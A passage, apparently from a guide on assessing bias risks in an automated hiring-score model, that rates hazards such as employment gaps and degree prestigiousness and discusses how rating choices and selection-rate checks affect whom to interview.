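| A gap in employment lowers the score, even if the applicant was caring for a relative | Moderate | Likely | Medium-high | Leave gaps out of the score and let applicants explain them |
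| An applicant lacks a licence that the law requires for the job | None | Systemic | None | None; record the legal requirement |
| A degree from a prestigious university raises the score | None | Systemic | None | None; record the employer's preference |

The analysis also has to follow each hazard to the next decision it affects. Here, that decision is whom to interview, so the employer has to act before the recruiter sends the invitations. It could compare the two groups' selection rates while it can still change the list. In the latest round, the comparison would have shown rates of 20% for group A and 14% for group B.

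The table is better than the FMEA row that one team scored 40 and another 810. It describes where the bias comes from, and "systemic" is clearly the right likelihood for a model that has learned a bias. But a vendor who doubts that the model is biased could still choose "rare", which would reduce the risk from critical to medium. The team would need to test the model for bias to settle the disagreement.

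The last two rows have the same ratings but deserve different treatment. The licence requirement is easy to defend because the employer can point to the law, whereas the university requirement rests only on the employer's preference. If one team member thinks this preference disadvantages people from poorer families and changes the impact to "moderate", the risk goes from none straight to high. The team should therefore ask the employer for evidence that graduates of these universities do the job better than similar applicants from elsewhere. If the employer has none, the team has no justification to record and should rate the row high.
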